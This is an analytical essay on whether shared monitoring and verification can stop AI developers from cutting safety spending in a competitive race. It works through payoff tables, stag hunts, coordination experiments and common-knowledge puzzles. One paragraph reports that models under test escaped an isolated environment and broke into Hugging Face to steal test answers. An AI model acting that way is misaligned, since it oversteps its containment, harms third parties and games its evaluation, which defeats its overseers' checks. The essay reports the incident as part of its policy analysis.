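# Monitoring and verification as a remedy for safety-investment races between AI developers

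## Why AI developers may cut safety spending, and what monitoring is meant to change

In a safety-investment race, each AI developer gains ground by spending less on making its systems safe, so all developers may end up with less safety than each would prefer. One proposed remedy is shared monitoring. If every developer could see its rivals keeping to agreed safety practices, and knew that its rivals could see the same of it, fear of falling behind would no longer be a reason to cut safety spending. Whether this holds is partly a question of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and partly a practical question of what outsiders can observe inside a company.

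On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies with the most capable ("frontier") models published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI may soon automate AI research and so speed up its own progress, and that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the count was 1,324 on August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

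The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A tally in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, puts them at about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. They agreed on little beyond the request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need to coordinate. In the technical sense, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it,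 and so on.

Press reports from the same weeks describe companies that would slow down only if their rivals did. Experts told Nolan that a company slowing alone would lose ground to less cautious competitors, so the companies wanted a verifiable slowdown that held everyone to the same rules. Anthropic had gone further in June, saying it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, in a passage quoted by Lawfare. At Davos in January, Amodei had called it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" on a mutual slowdown, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. He was speaking of geopolitical adversaries, and was confident that he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could settle matters between themselves.

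### What cutting safety buys, and who pays

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer uses to make its systems safe instead of more capable. It covers research into why models misbehave, security around test environments, and weeks of testing before a release. All of these resources have other uses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. All three use the same chips, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others. In the baseline, capability research takes 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers the rest. The 5 percent is an assumption, not a measurement of any company.

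Moving that 5 percent from safety into capability research might speed a developer up less than talk of a race suggests. Research has diminishing returns in Gan's model, where a developer must quadruple its research computing to double its pace. At full speed, a developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving the research share, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens this to 22.1 months. By the same formula, moving the whole safety share into capability research would save about half a month. A developer gains more by skipping four weeks of testing, which saves the full four weeks. Small leads can still matter where being early wins customers. Gan sets the reward so that each month of head start raises a developer's odds of winning the market against any one rival by about 8 percent.

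Other modellers assume a much larger incentive to cut safety. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) adopts a game from earlier work by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose in every round between safe development, which advances them by 1.0 units, and unsafe development, which advances them by 1.5. Over an average race of nine rounds, a company that always chooses unsafe development advances 13.5 units, compared with 9 for one that always chooses safe development. The unsafe choice earns more in any single round, whatever the rival does, but each unsafe round raises the chance that the company will lose all its earnings at the end of the race.

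In that game an accident ruins only the company that took the risk, but real accidents can also harm other companies. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had to detect and contain the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names a second victim, Modal Labs. OpenAI bore some of the harm, because it paused its own model training afterwards, but a company deciding how much to spend on containment has little commercial reason to consider the harm to others.

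Gan's model has the same feature on a larger scale. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them, so with three developers each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Developers can also underinvest in safety without a race to be first. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The provider may underinvest in safety because it is not fully compensated for the benefits. The competing firms, however, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, so competition does not necessarily reduce safety investment.

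### Two payoff tables

Suppose two developers each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to comply or to cut safety. Complying means keeping to an agreed or required safety practice, spending level or speed limit. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything a developer cares about: profit, market position and the share of accident harm it bears itself. Developer 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

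Table A: a prisoner's dilemma

| | Developer 2 complies | Developer 2 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 complies | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| Developer 1 cuts | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Table B: a stag hunt

| | Developer 2 complies | Developer 2 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 complies | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| Developer 1 cuts | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

A dominant choice leaves a player better off than any alternative, whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player gains by changing only its own choice.

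In Table A, cutting safety spending is the dominant strategy for each developer. A developer gets 8 by cutting and 6 by complying if its rival complies, and 3 by cutting and 0 by complying if its rival cuts. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to cut, which leaves each with 3, although each would get 6 if both complied.

The only change in Table B is that a lone cutter gets 5 instead of 8, because it now bears more of the accident risk it creates. Complying is now better than cutting if the rival complies (6 versus 5), but cutting is still better if the rival cuts (3 versus 0). There are therefore three equilibria, one where both comply, one where both cut, and one where each developer chooses at random with particular odds. A developer cuts only if it thinks its rival's probability of complying is below its belief threshold, the lowest probability at which complying is the better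 choice.

Axios called the industry's situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", which would be Table A. Anthropic's promise to slow down if others verifiably did so fits Table B instead, because in Table A a developer would cut safety spending even if it were certain that its rival would comply. But such promises are weak evidence of which table applies, because a company would have reason to make them whatever it planned to do. In both tables, a developer that intends to cut gains if it can persuade its rival to comply (8 instead of 3 in Table A, 5 instead of 3 in Table B).

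*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms advancing a technology that may at any moment cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm decides when to stop for good. When the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, as in Table A. When the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues, as in Table B. Roughly, if its rival has stopped and another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 20 percent, the firm stops once the chance of disaster in that year passes about 20 percent. The same two firms can therefore start in the game in Table A and move into the one in Table B as the technology becomes more dangerous.

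Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. In this model, racing at full speed is an equilibrium only when the danger is low or intermediate, and a pattern of restraint is an equilibrium when the danger is intermediate or high. Neither table covers the high-danger case, in which the danger alone is enough to break up the race. But developers disagree about how large the danger is, and nobody has measured it.

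### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

People often use "monitoring" for three separate activities. Suppose developers agree that each will put 10 percent of its computing power into safety research. Monitoring is collecting information on what a developer does, such as records of which jobs ran on its chips. Verification is using that information to judge, with a stated level of confidence, whether the developer complies. In this example, that means judging whether the jobs labelled "safety" are really safety research and whether they reach 10 percent. Enforcement is penalizing a developer found not to comply. An inspector may have complete records but be unable to interpret them, or may reach a firm verdict that has no consequences. Gan points out, for instance, that the White House accord six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for audits but sets no penalties.

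In a single play of Table A, perfect information about the rival doesn't change a developer's best choice, because cutting safety spending gives it a higher payoff whether the rival complies or cuts. A penalty that is certain to be applied must exceed 2 points to bring the lone cutter's payoff of 8 below the 6 it would get by complying. In Table B, a developer that is sure its rival will comply doesn't need the threat of a penalty to comply itself, so verification may be enough on its own.

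### Capability, safety effort and speed

A monitor could watch how capable a developer's models are, how much effort the developer puts into safety, or how fast its capabilities are advancing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows why capability and speed need separate treatment. Fudenberg and Koh model capability as the running total of past speed, and compare it with a safety threshold that rises steadily as alignment research and institutions improve. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. If that firm then pauses, its speed is zero but it remains dangerous until the threshold rises to its capability, so an inspector who measured only speed would miss the danger.

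An agreement on safety spending and an agreement on pacing also restrain different things. Gan tests this by imposing higher safety shares on three racing developers while leaving them free to choose their speed. When the safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, the developers raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. With better protection, each month of delay removes less danger, so they gain less by waiting. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 53.6 percent, but by less than it would have if their speed had not changed.

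A common limit on research instead leaves safety spending at 5 percent and gives safety knowledge more months to build up. If the limit may delay the developers by at most a year, the probability falls from 75 percent to 47 percent. With no cap on the delay, the limit that is best for the developers jointly extends the 18 months to 69 and lowers the probability to 6 percent. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario, not from data. The size of the rebound is also somewhat doubtful, because the developers in Gan's model lose nothing when they take computing power away from customers. At a 25 percent safety share they serve no customers, which no real company could keep up for long.

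The direction of the result still seems sound. A developer can meet a safety-spending target and still speed up by using resources taken from elsewhere, or obey a speed limit while letting its safety budget shrink. Amodei's November 2026 proposals accordingly list testing and auditing separately from a speed limit, as outlined in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### The remedy as a chain of claims

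The case for monitoring as a cure for safety-investment races comes down to four claims, each of which relies on the ones before it.

1. Breaches can be seen. Someone outside the developer can tell a real cut in safety, or a real burst of speed, from ordinary changes in its work.
2. Rivals learn of a breach in time. The detection lag, the time between a breach and the moment rivals or enforcers learn of it, is short enough that the cutter cannot first build a decisive lead.
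3. Each developer knows that the others know. A developer that privately trusts its rival may still cut if it suspects that the rival does not trust it.
4. This knowledge makes compliance the better choice, either by itself, as it can in Table B, or because discovery brings a cost large enough to outweigh the gain from cutting.

Even if all four hold on paper, managers have to act on what the monitor reports. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that they would. A company that promises to pause if others pause must act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which he thinks companies rarely do. He prefers that one company pause first, on its own terms, and resume training if nobody follows. Gan's results modestly support this approach. When one of his three developers permanently cuts its research to the level that the best common limit would set, the other two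 slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds all three.

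## How doubt about rivals leads developers to cut safety

In Table B, a developer that is sure its rival will comply does best by complying too, but few developers can be sure. Let p be the probability that developer 1 assigns to developer 2 complying. If developer 1 complies, it gets 6 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 6p. If it cuts safety, it gets 5 with probability p and 3 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p. Complying is at least as good when 6p ≥ 3 + 2p, which makes the belief threshold in Table B p = 0.75. A developer that puts p at 70 percent expects 4.2 from complying and 4.4 from cutting, so it cuts, even though it thinks its rival will probably comply and would prefer that both did.

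The threshold is high because a developer loses more by wrongly trusting its rival than by wrongly suspecting it. A developer that complies when its rival cuts gets 0 instead of 3, while one that cuts when its rival complies gets 5 instead of 6. Game theorists call cutting the risk-dominant choice, which in a symmetric game with two choices means that it does better against a rival who is equally likely to do either. At p = 0.5, cutting averages 4 and complying averages 3. Mutual compliance is payoff-dominant, meaning that both players prefer it to the other equilibrium, mutual cutting, but that alone doesn't make complying safe.

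Developer 2 faces the same calculation, so developer 1 also has to estimate what developer 2 expects it to do. Uncertainty about what other players will do, as distinct from uncertainty about facts of the world, is called strategic uncertainty. It gets worse with more rivals. If complying is worthwhile only when every rival complies, and the rivals decide independently, a developer with two rivals needs to believe each is at least about 87 percent likely to comply. With four rivals, the minimum rises to about 93 percent.

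By the same calculation, no value of p makes complying the better choice in Table A. Complying averages 6p and cutting averages 8p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 5p, so complying would do at least as well only if p were at least 3, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Removing doubt about the rival therefore cannot help there unless the payoffs also change.

### Groups that fail to coordinate

The best-known experiments on this kind of doubt come from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes them in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every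 unit of their own. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

Any effort level is an equilibrium in this game if all players choose it, and they all prefer the equilibrium at 7. But their first choices varied widely, and by the tenth round 72 percent of players had fallen to the lowest level, 1, which was the most common choice that round in every session.

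Misunderstanding of the game doesn't explain the collapse. Some of the same groups went on to play a version where effort cost nothing, so a player risked nothing by choosing 7. In that version, 84 percent chose 7 immediately, and 96 percent had reached it by the fifth round. Those rounds of nearly full cooperation didn't build lasting trust. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 percent of players fell to the lowest effort within five rounds.

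Pairs did much better. When the same two people stayed together, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend. Pairs did better than large groups partly because each person had to rely on only one other. If the others choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 beats choosing 1 when the chance that they all choose 7 is at least 50 percent. That takes 50 percent confidence in one person in a pair, but about 95 percent confidence in each of the other 14 people in a group of 15. Di Girolamo (2015) found the same pattern at sizes closer to the number of leading AI developers, with groups of three coordinating more easily than groups of six over ten rounds.

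These results are only a rough guide to how companies behave. Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) point out that the original conclusion about large groups is based on only seven independent observations, because players in the same group influence each other. The players were students who could earn at most about $35 and could not talk to each other, whereas AI companies can negotiate and sign contracts. The game best matches AI development when one careless developer can cause an accident that harms all the others, because the lowest safety effort then matters most.

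A few sessions bear directly on monitoring because the experimenters announced everyone's effort after each round, instead of only the group's lowest as they normally did. Crawford judges from those sessions that the fuller announcement would have made little difference. Even when players knew exactly what the others had done in the last round, they still had to guess what the others would do in the next one.

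### Doubt about where the danger lies

Developers are also unsure how far they can go before a disaster becomes likely, and this doubt has a different effect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied it with an experiment on climate change. Countries cutting emissions are usually thought to face a prisoner's dilemma, because each pays the full cost of its own cuts and gets only part of the benefit. They found that fear of crossing a dangerous threshold can turn this into a coordination game, such as the stag hunt, and that groups then almost always avoid the disaster. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did little harm, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay brought back the prisoner's dilemma.

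In an invented example, ten players can each pay into a common fund, and every player loses 50 if the fund falls short of a threshold. Suppose first that everyone knows the threshold is 100. If the other nine have paid 10 each, the last player will pay 10 to avoid losing 50. If the others have paid nothing, the last player won't pay, because avoiding the loss of 50 would take 100. Paying is worthwhile only if the others pay, as in a stag hunt. This remains true if the loss is equally likely to be 25 or 75, at least for a player who cares only about the average.

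Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200. Each extra unit in the fund lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 200, which is worth 0.25 to each of the ten players, or 2.5 in total. The group would gain if everyone paid, but each unit costs the player who pays it 1, so nobody has a reason to pay, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust among the players would not solve it.

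Whether the players can sustain full payment depends on the width of the range. If the threshold lies somewhere between 80 and 120, each unit paid within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 40. That is worth 1.25 to the player who pays it, more than it costs, so the players can again sustain full payment. In this example, they can do so when the range is narrower than 50. In a later experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. A later review of these experiments, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold usually end in catastrophe but still cooperate more than groups that face no threshold.

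AI developers are in doubt both about their rivals and about the level of capability at which a disaster becomes likely. Monitoring can reduce doubt about rivals, because an inspector can find out how much computing power a rival puts into safety research or how fast it trains new models. But an inspector can't find out the dangerous level of capability, because the monitored company doesn't know it either. Safety research and testing might narrow the range of possible levels, and sharing accident records between companies could help a little. If the range stays wide, developers may remain in a situation like Table A even if each can see everything the others do.

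### Which table fits AI

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats the game as changeable. It lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: high trust that others will cooperate, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small advantage from defecting alone, and a large shared loss if everyone defects. In Table B, trust is p and the other four conditions correspond to the four payoffs. Any one of these 2-point changes lowers the belief threshold from 0.75 to 0.5: raising the payoff for mutual compliance from 6 to 8, raising the lone complier's payoff from 0 to 2, lowering the lone cutter's payoff from 5 to 3, or lowering the payoff for mutual cutting from 3 to 1.

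Monitoring affects p, a developer's trust that its rival will comply. The other conditions determine how large p must be, so an agreement that also reduces what a developer can gain by cutting safety alone requires less trust, and its inspections can be less convincing. In Table A, no level of trust is enough unless mutual compliance is at least as good for a developer as cutting safety while its rival complies.

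LaCroix and Mohseni (2022), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, start from the less hopeful assumption of a social dilemma in which nobody has an individual incentive to follow ethical guidelines for AI. They model a population in which successful strategies spread, and find that chance fluctuations can still make cooperation viable. They recommend seeking cooperation in small groups, where it requires little sacrifice and the participants believe that the risk of failure is high. The advice on group size agrees with the minimum-effort experiments, although the model describes populations that adapt over time, not two companies reasoning through one decision.

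The main dispute is over the size of the shared danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND. The study begins with a prisoner's dilemma between two developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. When the expected harm from losing control of the AI exceeds the advantage of being first, the game becomes a coordination game where mutual restraint is stable. Fudenberg and Koh's first model switches similarly, from Table A to Table B, as the technology becomes more dangerous.

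Developers who disagree about the danger may also be playing different games. Suppose developer 1 has the payoffs in Table B but thinks there is a 30 percent chance that developer 2 considers the danger small and has the payoffs in Table A, in which case developer 2 would certainly cut safety. Even if developer 1 is sure that a rival with Table B payoffs would comply, p cannot exceed 0.7, which is below the threshold. Even if only a minority of developers think the danger is exaggerated, that can therefore be enough to make a worried developer cut safety.

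### The cancellation effect

Tan argues that no shared danger, however large, slows a race that is already under way. In Tan's model two rivals can each deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of a safe AGI system, π is the probability that it is safe, and I is what the leader has to invest. D is each side's loss if the system is unsafe, and S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The expected payoffs are:

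- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

With V = 100, π = 0.8, I = 10, D = 400 and S = 0 (the winner takes everything), the leader expects a prize of 80, a disaster loss of 80 and a cost of 10, for a total of −10. The follower gets no prize and expects the same disaster loss, for a total of −80. The leader expects to lose, but still does 70 points better than the follower. If the disaster is ten times as bad (D = 4,000), the leader expects −730 and the follower −800, so the difference is still 70.

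The difference doesn't change because both payoffs contain the term (1 − π)D, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I. This is the cancellation effect. With these numbers, leading beats following when V exceeds 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 112.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because rivals in it deploy even though each expects to lose by doing so. A larger D widens the region.

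The algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following. A developer might also expect neither side to deploy for now. Tan measures whether deploying is worthwhile against a payoff of zero, so zero is a natural value for mutual waiting. Suppose that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. The average payoff is then −45. One developer's payoffs are as follows, and its rival's are the mirror image.

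Table C: Tan's example with mutual waiting added

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0 | −80 |
| Developer deploys | −10 | −45 |

This is a stag hunt. Waiting is better if the rival waits (0 versus −10), and deploying is better if the rival deploys (−45 versus −80). The developer waits if it thinks its rival is at least 78 percent likely to wait. The size of the disaster, D, again affects the choice. Raising D from 400 to 4,000 lowers this threshold from 78 percent to about 5 percent, because deploying against a rival that would have waited then yields −730 instead of −10.

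Anywhere in the suicide region, deploying alone is worse than mutual waiting, so the developers are in something like Table B. Above the region, as when V is 150, they are in Table A instead. Deploying alone then brings an expected 30, which beats waiting even when the rival waits. If both try to deploy, they average −25, so both would be better off if they both waited, but neither has a reason to wait.

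Tan replies that the RAND study describes the choice before a race begins, whereas once a race has started, each side takes its rival's acceleration as given. In the terms used here, Tan sets p at zero. Tan's conclusion follows if each side believes this about its rival, but monitoring is meant to change that belief. Tan partly accepts this point, agreeing that if reliable monitoring confirmed that a rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader could go back to weighing the risk.

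The cancellation also requires the disaster to be equally likely no matter who deploys or when. Suppose that when one developer holds back, its rival is less hurried and spends longer on safety, which raises π from 0.8 to 0.9. If D is 400, the follower expects −40, so leading is still better. If D is 4,000, the follower expects −400 and the leader −730, so holding back is better by 330.

Tan also considers the case where each developer believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's. If a developer puts its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, a D of 400 adds 40 points to the advantage of going first, and a larger D adds more. Developers who are worried about disaster and confident in their own safety work then have the strongest reason to hurry. By the same formula, a developer that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to let that rival lead.

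The assumption that the follower gets nothing fits a contest between states where the winner dominates the loser completely, which is the case Tan has in mind. It fits companies less well, because several of them can sell similar models. If the follower keeps 40 percent of the prize, leading beats following only when V exceeds 62.5, compared with 12.5 when the follower gets nothing, and if the two share the prize equally, leading never beats following.

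### Experiments with an AI race

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* how people play the race game that the language-model study described earlier had borrowed. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants raced in pairs. In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had advanced furthest at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

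Only the winner risked a setback that would wipe out its earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate what players can expect if each must choose either Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout. Two Safe players expect 59 points each in every treatment. Two Unsafe players expect 61.2 points each at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27.2 at 60 percent and 6.8 at 90 percent. In the two riskier treatments, the simplified race is a stag hunt. The payoffs imply that, at a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player should choose Safe only if they think the other is at least 68 percent likely to do the same. At 90 percent, that threshold falls to 3 percent.

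Participants did not behave that way. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent risk and 56.4 percent at 90 percent risk. The researchers had preregistered this comparison, committing to it in writing before collecting data, and it showed practically no effect (a standardised difference of −0.03). Their other preregistered prediction also failed, because participants' appetite for risk, measured before the race with a choice among gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

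In the real game, unlike the simplified one, a player can cut safety in a single round. Against a rival that always plays Safe, one early Unsafe choice gives a lead of half a step for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race at the 90 percent maximum, this carries a 10 percent setback risk and brings the whole prize instead of half. The expected total is about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore find that always playing Safe is not an equilibrium in any treatment once players can also copy each other's moves. This is an argument against assuming that AI companies are in Table B, because a race that looks like a stag hunt when the choice is all or nothing can still reward a small, early cut.

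The researchers added the 10 percent treatment after seeing the first results. Its participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, a small to moderate increase over the other two treatments (standardised differences of 0.34 and 0.32). But the treatments ran at different times and drew different people. About 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in risk may therefore not be the only cause of the increase.

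All the findings about rivals and race position are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the preregistered tests had failed. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, equivalent to going from a 50 to a 70 percent chance. The preregistered type of model allows for some pairs being more inclined to Unsafe than others. In that model, when the players were level and the player's own last choice had been Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice was associated with odds only about 1.3 times as high, which just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The association may partly reflect similarities between paired players rather than reactions to each other.

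The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe, which fits the idea that people who fall behind take more risks. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left the player's first move out of the analysis. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting any of these associations as causal.

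Participants in the experiment saw their opponent's last move, earnings, setback risk and progress after every round, and still chose Unsafe about 58 percent of the time. They had no way to make an agreement, and could punish an opponent only by choosing Unsafe themselves. The experiment did not test the effect of monitoring, because it had no comparison group without this information.

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* compared the 340 people with seven language models, using 60 player histories from each model. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for three Google Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human rate at 54 percent, but its choices were less closely related to its opponent's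 last move. When the researchers trained a separate program to predict each group's next move, the opponent's last move supplied 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

These findings are exploratory too, and the study gives reasons not to treat the models as stand-ins for company managers. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The researchers also varied the instructions given to five of the seven models. Describing the company's executive as very risk-seeking instead of very cautious raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. But among the human participants, measured risk appetite had almost no relation to Unsafe play (a correlation of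 −0.015).

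## How shared monitoring creates common knowledge

Suppose an inspector visits both developers in Table B and finds that both complied this quarter. Each will comply next quarter only if it thinks its rival is at least 75 percent likely to comply too. Knowing that its rival complied this quarter helps a developer estimate that likelihood, but the rival faces the same decision. The rival's choice therefore depends on what it knows about the developer and on what it thinks the developer knows.

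### Levels of knowledge

Suppose a developer with no findings about its rival cuts safety, because it can't be 75 percent sure that the rival won't. The inspector privately gives each developer the findings on both. Developer 1 now knows that developer 2 complied, but not whether developer 2 has the findings. If developer 2 doesn't have them, it will cut safety next quarter. So even though developer 1 knows that developer 2 complied, it will also cut safety unless it is at least 75 percent sure that developer 2 has the findings.

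The inspector then tells each developer, again in private, that the other has the findings. Developer 1 now knows that developer 2 has them, but doesn't know that developer 2 got the same message. For all developer 1 knows, developer 2 is still unsure whether developer 1 has the findings, and a developer with that doubt cuts, as developer 1 would have before this message. Developer 1 may therefore still cut. Another private message would remove this doubt but leave a similar one a level higher, about whether developer 2 knows that developer 1 knows that developer 2 has the findings.

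*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) calls a fact shared knowledge to depth one when everyone knows it, to depth two when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge is shared knowledge to every depth. The philosopher David Lewis used the idea of common knowledge in 1969 to explain conventions such as driving on the right, and the game theorist Robert Aumann defined it mathematically in 1976.

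Computer scientists call this difficulty the coordinated attack problem. Two generals can win only if they attack together, and they communicate through messengers whom the enemy may capture. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves that if a plan ensures neither general ever attacks alone, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. *Common knowledge revisited* recounts another of their results, that when delivery isn't guaranteed, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been common knowledge without them. Together, these results mean that the generals never attack under such a plan, however many messengers get through.

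### The electronic mail game

The generals refuse any risk of attacking alone, while a developer in Table B needs only 75 percent confidence. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that players who accept some risk can still fail to coordinate. His game requires two possible situations and one player who knows which is real.

Suppose the two developers face either high danger, with the payoffs in Table B, or low danger, with the payoffs in Table A, where cutting is dominant. The two situations are equally likely. Developer 1 runs a test and learns which one holds. If the danger is high, its computer automatically sends a message to developer 2, whose computer automatically confirms receipt. Developer 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 0.1 probability of being lost. Then both developers choose.

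1. Developer 1 finds that the danger is low. It cuts, because cutting is dominant in Table A.
2. Developer 2 receives nothing. Either the danger is low (probability 0.5), or it is high and the message went astray (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). Developer 2 therefore puts 91 percent on low danger, in which case developer 1 cuts. It cuts too.
3. Developer 1 finds that the danger is high, sends its message and gets no confirmation. Either its message went astray (0.1) or the message arrived and the confirmation went astray (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that its own message was the one to fail is 0.1/0.19, which is 1/1.9, or about 53 percent. In that case developer 2 has received nothing and cuts. Developer 1 can be at most 47 percent confident that developer 2 will comply, well below 75 percent, so it cuts.
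4. Developer 2 receives the message, confirms it and hears nothing more. By the same arithmetic, it puts 53 percent on its confirmation having gone astray, which would leave developer 1 waiting for a confirmation and cutting. So developer 2 cuts.

The same calculation applies at every further step. On average nine messages arrive before one fails, so when the danger is high, both developers usually know it, know that the other knows it, and so on for several levels. They still both cut, and each gets 3 instead of 6.

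More reliable equipment doesn't solve the problem, because even if only one message in a million were lost, a sender who heard nothing would still think its own message slightly more likely to have failed than the reply. Changing the payoffs can help, because the argument works only when the belief threshold is above that 47 percent. Suppose an agreement raises a lone complier's payoff in Table B from 0 to 2 and lowers a lone cutter's from 5 to 3. The threshold then falls to 25 percent, so developer 1 can comply without waiting for a confirmation.

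Dropping the confirmations also helps. If the developers agree in advance that developer 1 will send a single message and expect no reply, developer 1 is 90 percent sure that it arrived. When the danger is high, complying then has an expected payoff of 5.4, against 4.8 for cutting, provided that developer 2 complies whenever it gets the message. Developer 1 will comply alone one time in ten, but neither developer has to wonder whether a confirmation arrived. The unending confirmations cause the trouble because a developer that expects a reply and doesn't get one becomes less confident than before.

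### A report that everyone sees at once

A public announcement can change behaviour even when everyone present already knows what it says. *Common knowledge revisited* discusses a well-known puzzle that shows this. In its smallest version, two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Each therefore knows that at least one of them is muddy. Their father says so aloud, then asks whether either knows if their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each has worked out that the other would have said yes the first time on seeing a clean forehead. They could not have worked this out without the father's statement, since neither knew that the other knew there was any mud.

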